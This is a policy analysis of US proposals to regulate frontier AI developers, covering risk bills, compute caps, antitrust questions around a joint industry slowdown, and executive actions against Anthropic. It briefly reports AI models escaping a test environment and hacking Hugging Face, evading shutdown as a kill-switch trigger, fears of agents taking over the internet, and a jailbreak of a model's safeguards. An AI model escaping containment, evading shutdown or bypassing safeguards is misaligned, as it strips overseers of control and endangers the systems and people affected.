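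In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that allowing only companies that comply to operate would "break Big Tech's grip on AI". Most of that effect would come from the separation rules, which Congress could enact without charters, as it did for railways and coal. Charters would make the rules easier to enforce, because the authority could refuse to renew the charter of a company that had evaded them instead of suing it. They would also put outsiders on company boards, which a separation law alone would not do.

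### Bills that regulate risk

Most of the other federal proposals aim to prevent disasters and do not regulate ownership. Three of them use numerical criteria to define which models or companies they cover.

| Bill | Threshold | What the government could do | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations in training | Test models, and bar their release if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million |
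| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations in training, with heavier duties for firms with more revenue and AI spending | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Up to $10 million for breaking an order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing in training and at least $500 million of related revenue a year | Order a company to slow down or shut off a model | Up to $20 million |

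The first two thresholds are in operations and the third is in dollars, but they are close to each other today. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost about $111 million at $2 each. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed that many operations in about 32 hours.

The two thresholds will diverge as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves, 10^26 operations will cost about $55 million, so the operations threshold will cover smaller companies. The dollar threshold will correspond to about 2 × 10^26 operations, so it will cover fewer runs of a given size. Neither threshold accounts for better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

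**The Hawley-Blumenthal bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Developers above the threshold would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, for testing. Within 360 days, the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

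Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* expects the fine to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at the minimum of $1 million a day. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the minimum fine would cost it little more than 1% of revenue, but it could ruin a small open-weight developer. The bill also covers open-source releases, and if testing delayed those, customers would have fewer alternatives to closed models. The tests must look for serious harm to competition, among other incidents, but the bill offers no remedy for it.

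Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in July 2026. The bill would license auditors instead of developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether it keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low, and give that organisation access to its records at any time. A developer is "very large" if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, counting affiliates. All five leading developers would probably qualify.

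The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new evidence. No other federal official could restrict a model on that ground. States could no longer set their own rules for frontier developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing or incident reporting.

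A developer counts as "large" only if it passes both the revenue and spending tests, so a lab that spent $20 billion on training and sold nothing would avoid the heavier duties. It would not need an outside verifier, even if it had the strongest AI in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its internal models.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to use the switch. Triggers could include a model evading shutdown, or conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The department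 would update the definitions every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

According to PolicyRisk (2026), the bill covers companies that run or offer the system to third parties, so it would not cover a lab that kept its model to itself. Among companies that sell, the revenue test exempts small firms and does not hinder entry to the market. A shutdown would send one developer's customers to its rivals, but only while the order lasted.

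**The Sanders-Casar ban.** In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. They also propose a temporary pause in advanced AI development.

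A permanent ban would address the gravest form of concentration, a small group with AI far stronger than anyone else's, by letting nobody have it. It would also tend to shrink the leaders' advantage, since open-weight developers are close behind and could catch up within a few months once the leaders had to stop at the ceiling. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres, and would probably still earn most of the revenue. The ban would need a clearer definition of human performance, since a developer could argue for years about whether a model that beats people at mathematics but fails at simpler tasks has matched it.

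### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Opponents of licensing often argue that it would entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. The argument has four premises: compliance costs are largely fixed, the regulator can keep newcomers out, incumbents influence the regulator, and newcomers would otherwise enter.

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at small firms. Compliance costs of $30 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace, but half the revenue of a lab with sales of $60 million. Evidence from drug regulation suggests that strict rules can hurt small firms more. From 1962, American drug companies had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that the tighter rules severely reduced research productivity at small firms, while the largest companies gained sales because they faced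 less competition.

The standard reply is to exempt small firms by setting thresholds, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does this fairly well. The lab with $60 million of revenue would face the "large" developer's duties only if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. The $30 million would then be about 9% of its annual AI spending, which is a real burden but much smaller than its compute bill. The Act lets the responsible official raise the thresholds as training gets cheaper but not lower them, so the exemption cannot shrink, even if better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous.

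A regulator's power to refuse newcomers was especially harmful in air travel. From 1938, American airlines needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which considered whether the public needed another carrier. A Senate subcommittee found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic service and granted none. Congress opened the market in 1978, and new airlines soon appeared even though they still had to pass a separate federal safety inspection. An AI licence that depends on whether a model is safe should therefore keep out fewer newcomers than one that depends on whether the country needs another lab. Legislators voting on a charter could apply either test.

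Labs' influence over the regulator is harder to prevent, because few people outside the labs understand frontier models and officials may hope to work for a lab later. Anthropic has already drafted its own bill. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under this draft, federal authorities could halt a model only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and labs might pay the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. The similarity is weak evidence that Anthropic wrote them, since California's earlier frontier law also used them, but it shows how closely the legislation matches what one incumbent finds acceptable.

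Auditors paid by the labs could become lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008 when bond issuers paid for their ratings. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules, annual reports by Congress's audit office and the loss of an auditor's licence if the models it verified prove unsafe. But in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warns that the rules will be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

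The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers voluntary standards from NIST, which usually develops them with industry. These would cost a newcomer less than a licence, but they would do little to limit incumbents' influence, because the companies that help write the standards may then ignore them.

The argument that licensing protects incumbents assumes that newcomers would otherwise enter, and for frontier AI this is its weakest premise. Many people blamed new regulation when the number of new US banks fell from about 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to about one a year in the years after it. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2016 that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. A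 new frontier lab already needs billions of dollars and many scarce chips, so a safety licence probably deters few companies that could otherwise compete. Licensing would do more harm if its thresholds caught open-weight developers and start-ups that adapt existing models.

### A cap on compute per firm

A charter can also limit size, and banking has a modest precedent. In 1994 Congress barred banks from buying a bank in another state if the merged company would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. The rule exempts growth without mergers and purchases of failing banks. The exemption for failing banks allowed JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank and already above 10%, to buy First Republic in 2023.

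For AI, suppose Congress forbade any developer to use more than one million H100-equivalents at a time. No federal bill discussed here contains such a cap. On Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, it would have bound three of the five leading developers:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Allowed under the cap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,000,000 | 43% |
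| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,000,000 | 37% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1,000,000 | 16% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 996,000 | None |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 615,000 | None |

Unlike an antitrust suit, the cap would apply to a lab that grew through better research or kept its best model for itself. But the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would fall only from about 2,200 to about 2,060, since even five equal developers would have an index of 2,000. If two new labs shared the 1.5 million H100-equivalents freed by the cap, the index would drop to about 1,470. The benefit depends on who gets the spare chips, which might go to video recommendations if there are no new developers.

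A cap on owning AI compute would bind different companies than a cap on using it. If no company could own more than 10% of the world's AI compute, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to sell chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic could still rent as much as they liked. A 10% cap on use would have bound only OpenAI at the end of 2025, with Google DeepMind just below the limit. Congress would need both caps to limit control through both ownership and use.

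Developers could try to evade either cap in several ways. A developer could set up a sister company with its own allowance, so the law would have to count affiliates together, as the FRONTIER Act does for its revenue and spending tests. That bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, although a court would probably correct the drafting error. It would be harder to prevent two independent labs from each training half of a system and licensing that half to the other.

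A lab could also move its customers to the servers of cloud providers, which already sell Anthropic's Claude models. If the computing behind those sales counted as the cloud provider's, Anthropic could reserve its whole allowance for research and training. If it counted as Anthropic's, Anthropic would need to know and report how much hardware each provider was using. Compliance would be easier to inspect under a rule that counted data centres. An earlier U.S. Senate bill defined a covered data centre as machines in one place with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. But a company could stay below that threshold by building two sites of 90,000 H100s each.

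The cap would loosen as algorithms improved, even if every lab complied. If better algorithms doubled what a lab could do with each chip every year, one million H100-equivalents could do after three years what eight million could do at the start. The cap would then mostly preserve the labs' relative positions and somewhat slow the leaders' absolute progress. H100-equivalents compare peak speed, so labs would also favour chips with more memory and faster connections, which do more useful work at the same peak speed.

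The immediate loss of capability might be modest. The Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead over China implies that each doubling of training compute adds a little over three months to a lead. OpenAI's cut from 1.74 million to one million is about 0.8 of a doubling, which would set it back less than three months. This is only a rough guide because the estimate was for countries, and the setback would grow each year that the cap stayed fixed while labs elsewhere expanded. Customers would be affected sooner, because a lab with too few chips to serve everyone would raise its prices. A law meant to restrain the largest developers might therefore increase their profit on each sale.

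The effect on safety could go either way. Slower growth at the frontier would give researchers more time to study each generation of models, and it would be harder for one group to pull far ahead. But labs of equal size might race harder, and a lab short of compute might cut safety experiments before it cut training runs. Congress could exempt compute used for safety research, but labs would then have a strong incentive to call their work safety research. Much of the work that makes models more reliable is in fact safety research, but it also makes the models more useful.

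## Antitrust exemptions for a joint slowdown

Congress could cap every developer's compute by law, or the leading labs could agree on a limit among themselves. In September 2026, the heads of four of those labs publicly backed slower development. American antitrust law may forbid the labs from agreeing on a limit, even to prevent a catastrophe, unless the government grants an exemption.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

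Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It applies to rivals of any size, whereas a monopolisation case needs a dominant firm. A lab may slow down on its own, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. If two labs promise each other to pause, neither has to fear that the other will overtake it, and their customers may wait longer for better models.

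Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that defendants cannot justify them by their good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering joining a slowdown, warns that a court could see the pact as a bare restriction of output, which is illegal per se. A safety justification would then be unlikely to save it.

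Labs could reply that they would still sell as much AI as customers wanted, and that judges should examine an unfamiliar arrangement before condemning it. But they might lose even under that fuller examination, known as the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The labs would need a different argument, for instance that common safety tests make customers more willing to buy AI, but that would justify a shared test much better than an agreed limit on the pace of development.

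Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of jointly delaying pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pact would aim to make products better for the public, but it would look much like these agreements, which made products worse.

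The risk depends on what exactly the labs do together. In rough order:

| Act | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab slows down by itself | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Labs jointly ask Congress for a limit | Very low | Courts protect joint petitions to the government |
| Labs share findings about dangerous behaviour in models | Low, if they leave out prices and launch dates | Each lab still decides what to do with the findings |
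| Labs write a common safety test that each may use or ignore | Low to moderate | Judges weigh benefits and harms, and the risk grows if the test shuts out rivals |
| Labs promise to release no model that fails the test | High | The promise keeps products off the market |
| Labs agree on a ceiling for compute or the speed of progress | Highest | It is the closest to a limit on output |

A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project with the government owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust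 waiver suggests.

### The call for a slowdown and the waiver request

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development but not halting it. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He also feared that a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

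He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other labs did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step posed the legal problem. Amodei suggested that the government need not join the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

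OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, though in fairly vague terms. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and accepted outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

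Altman soon added that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, then disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a broader agreement to slow down, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Senator Josh Hawley, whose own bill would regulate the labs heavily, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law so that they could collaborate.

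### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they claim that the slowdown makes subscriptions less valuable. They argue that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

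The plaintiffs have no leaked documents or confidential witnesses and rely on what the executives said in public (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait suggests OpenAI went ahead anyway.

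The plaintiffs' argument is clever, but proving an agreement will be hard. Nobody named a limit, a date or a penalty, and three words from Musk are weak evidence of a commitment. A company that asks whether a plan is lawful may just be careful. Even if they proved an agreement, the plaintiffs would have to show that the labs released worse models, or released them later, than they otherwise would have.

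The suit can discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less, and 20 million people paid for a year, the damages would be $480 million. The law triples that to $1.44 billion, and winning plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the claims against SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the four companies made an illegal agreement.

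### Opposition in October and November

In October the administration called the waiver request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Critics of big business agreed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed their own way to organise safety talks. Some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

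In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected antitrust experts' views on an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing safety findings, which is probably legal already, but not for a joint limit on progress, because subscribers could still sue.

That month, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and AI firms and the President had favoured similar steps in a September accord.

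On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, also sued the same four companies and Meta, asking a California state court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. The nonprofits rely on the state's unfair competition law and allege a danger to public health, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. An antitrust exemption would help the labs against the subscribers but not the nonprofits.

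### Three forms of exemption

An agency waiver would not fully protect the labs. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but subscribers and state governments could still sue under the Sherman Act.

A **business review letter** tells a company whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan the company has described. In 2020 the department said it would not challenge a plan by drug companies to exchange information about manufacturing antibody treatments for COVID-19. The FTC and private plaintiffs can still sue despite a letter, and the department can change its mind.

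**Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act** of 1950 give more protection. The government can invite competitors to cooperate on a need related to national defence, and companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including those brought by customers. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would meet the need. Officials attend the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

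An AI slowdown might qualify, because the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. But the Attorney General would have to make the finding under a president who has called the prospect of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". A court might also doubt that the Act covers an agreement to slow development, because the Act was designed to get more equipment made.

A **statute** is the most secure form of exemption, and Congress can make it as narrow as it likes. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. It has reportedly gone into the annual defence bill. The exemption would make the labs' lawyers more comfortable with the safer kinds of cooperation, but it would not cover a joint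 ceiling on compute.

### What past exemptions did

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 exempted whole industries from antitrust law. Trade associations wrote more than 500 "codes of fair competition", each binding on every firm in its industry once the President approved it. Many codes kept prices up or limited production, which was partly intended, since the government hoped to end the fall in prices during the Depression.

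The cotton textile code is the closest precedent for a compute cap. It limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week, so mills that had competed by running all night lost that advantage. Small firms in many industries complained that the largest had written the rules, and a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow largely agreed with them in 1934. The Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935 because Congress had handed over its lawmaking power with hardly any standards for using it.

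Insurers got a longer-lasting exemption. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1944 that antitrust law applied to them, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 largely reversed this wherever a state regulated the business. Insurers could then pool their records of past claims, which small companies needed to price risks they had rarely covered. They also used joint bureaus to set rates. The Act never protected boycotts, and in 1993 the Supreme Court let states pursue part of a suit alleging that insurers had used one to force changes in standard liability policies. Congress did not end most of the exemption for health insurance until January 2021.

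When insurers pooled their claims records, it helped small firms, but setting rates jointly mostly helped the insurers. Sharing safety findings resembles pooling records, while a joint limit on the speed of AI development resembles joint rates. An exemption for AI could let developers share safety findings without letting them agree on a speed limit. It could also forbid boycotts and expire after a few years.

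### Would a pact fix the leaders' positions?

Competitors face the same incentives in a dangerous race as in a price war. Suppose two labs each earn 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race, and if only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns 2. Each lab earns more by racing whatever the other does (10 instead of 8, or 5 instead of 2), so both race and earn 5 instead of 8. Two shops deciding whether to cut prices face the same choice, and they too would gain from a binding agreement, but at their customers' expense. The labs' gain could come from a lower risk of disaster, which would benefit everyone, or from cheaper research and less pressure to improve their products, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

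A weak pact would be more likely to destroy the signatories' lead than to protect it. The four companies in the subscribers' suit used about 32% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they halved their rate of progress while all other developers kept their current pace, open-weight developers, about four months behind, would catch up in eight months, and China, six and a half months behind, would catch up in 13.

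These figures assume that the followers advance independently. Many partly learn from the leaders' models, so they would slow down too and the gap would last longer. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and measures against copying models. Combined with a pact, these would help the current leaders stay ahead. China Daily called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

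Among the signatories, the result depends on the kind of limit:

- **A limit on growth** preserves the order. If every lab could expand its compute by 50% a year, OpenAI would still have 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI after two years, and the gap between them would have grown from 1.1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.
- **A common ceiling** lets the smaller labs catch up. With a ceiling of two million, SpaceXAI could eventually match OpenAI.
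- **A checkpoint** requires a lab whose model reaches some dangerous capability to prove that it is safe before going further. The leader gets there first and has to wait, while the others approach and can learn from its safety work.

The cartel objection is therefore strongest against growth limits and weakest against checkpoints, although even a checkpoint can hurt newcomers if passing it is expensive. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A bill like that, like the cost of a licence, burdens a small lab far more than a large one. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes this as a classic way to raise rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts a burden and asks governments to impose it on everyone else. Size-based thresholds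 would answer much of that objection.

### A pact among firms or a limit set by law

Congress could impose the same limit on every developer, and the labs would then need no exemption. Several objections would disappear, but not all of them:

| Objection | Pact among firms | Limit set by law |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who meet to discuss safety may also settle prices or launch dates | Applies | Mostly disappears, because they need not meet |
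| Nobody elected the people who choose the limit | Applies | Disappears |
| Firms that stay out gain ground | Applies to every outsider | Applies only to firms beyond the law's reach |
| Signatories may cheat | Applies strongly, unless the pact is enforceable | Applies less, with inspectors and fines |
| The limit may protect the leaders | Applies | Applies |
| The rules may come too late | Applies less | Applies strongly |

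Cigarette advertising shows why a law does not remove the fifth objection. In 1969 American tobacco companies offered to stop advertising on television if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. Congress instead banned broadcast advertising from January 1971. The companies saved a lot of money, and new brands lost the best way to reach smokers. The economist Woodrow Eckard concluded in 1991 that the ban had weakened competition. The law gave the companies much of what their own pact would have, although Congress passed it openly and the public could change it.

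Amodei called regulation of all American frontier firms the most effective method, since it reaches those unwilling to cooperate. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting voluntary standards in the meantime, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary exemption but a poor one for a permanent exemption, because firms that benefit from their own rules have less reason to want Congress to replace them. An exemption could lapse on a fixed date or as soon as a statutory limit takes effect, and officials could attend the talks and publish any limit the labs agree on.

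## Restraining firms and empowering the government

A licence, an access duty or an officially supervised pact lets public officials make decisions that companies used to make. Critics object that laws against concentrated private control therefore hand that control to the state, and above all to the president, who appoints most of the officials and commands the armed forces. Governments also have powers that labs lack, such as fining people, jailing them and sending soldiers.

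### Powers to permit, to direct and to own

The objection is stronger against some tools than others, because they give officials different kinds of power. A power to permit lets an official stop something a firm wants to do, such as releasing a model. A power to direct lets the official make a firm do something it doesn't want to do, such as building a surveillance system. Under public ownership the government runs the lab itself, so there is no outside company that could refuse.

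Officials can use licensing for more than its intended purpose, even though it looks like the mildest of these powers. A regulator who can delay a release can ask the firm for a favour in return for faster approval, and the firm may agree without any order that a court could review.

How freely officials can choose between firms also matters. A ban on cloud providers owning labs treats all of them alike, so it leaves officials little room to favour particular firms. They have much more when a regulator allocates scarce chips or Congress votes on one company's charter. Antitrust suits fall in between, since judges decide them but the government chooses whom to sue. In 1971 President Nixon told the Justice Department to drop an appeal against the conglomerate ITT, though he soon relented.

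### From atomic monopoly to licensed reactors

The United States put a dangerous new technology, nuclear energy, under public ownership from the start. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. Private firms could not own power reactors or patent weapons.

Taxpayers had paid about $2 billion for the wartime bomb project, and many legislators did not want to give the results to a few contractors. They also hoped that secrecy would preserve the American lead. The fiercest argument was over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, and scientists who had worked on the bomb helped the civilian side win.

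Public ownership kept control concentrated. Companies such as General Electric still ran plants under contract, and a few officials made the largest decisions. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, after a debate that most of Congress and the public never heard.

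By 1954 the case for a government monopoly was weaker. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, Britain was building a power station, and President Eisenhower preferred private utilities to a federal one. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and own reactors under AEC licences, while the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

The AEC now had to promote the industry as well as license it. In 1956 its safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report and granted the permit. Congress responded in 1957 by making such reports public and hearings compulsory. The reactor partly melted down in 1966. In 1974 Congress assigned promotion and licensing to separate agencies.

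The 1954 Act also required the AEC to get the Attorney General's advice on antitrust before licensing a commercial reactor. Until 1970 the commission avoided this step by licensing power reactors as research projects.

Licensing is a closer precedent for AI than government ownership. The government already owned the nuclear industry in 1946, but it would have to buy or seize today's AI labs, and Anthropic alone was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price. Whoever licenses AI should not also be responsible for helping American labs win a race, because the Atomic Energy Commission made the mistake of both regulating and promoting its industry.

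### Eighteen days of export controls

The executive can already block a model without a licensing law. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not identify foreign users in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

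Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised the warning with the Treasury Secretary. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and suppliers, and it also sells competing models. Nothing suggests that Jassy had a commercial motive, and a partner who finds a security hole ought to report it. But a rival could make the same kind of report in bad faith, and outsiders could not tell without published evidence or a hearing.

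Officials first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. He reserved the right to reconsider.

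A legal technology firm with developers in Canada had sued, but few lawsuits reach a judgment in 18 days. The government soon no longer needed formal orders. Lau and colleagues report that near the end of June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the White House because officials asked it to. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best products, so it had good reason to agree, and courts have little to review when the government only makes a request.

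On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy and work with Congress on a statutory framework. They warned that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese open-weight models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process.

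The episode weakens the objection that an AI licensing law would create a dangerous new power, because the power already exists and has few limits. A statute could narrow it, but only if it also limited the other powers officials could use instead. The Secretary of Commerce, who would hold the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models, also administers export controls, and could otherwise use whichever power had fewer safeguards.

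### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the government's power to direct an AI firm. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

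On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

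On the 27th, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from its main suppliers of computing power. Because there are so few cloud providers, a government can close a lab by scaring three or four companies out of supplying it.

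The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law derived from a 2010 statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
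| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the Pentagon had installed it | Yes, through training |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful and unconstitutional | Upheld, 2–1 |

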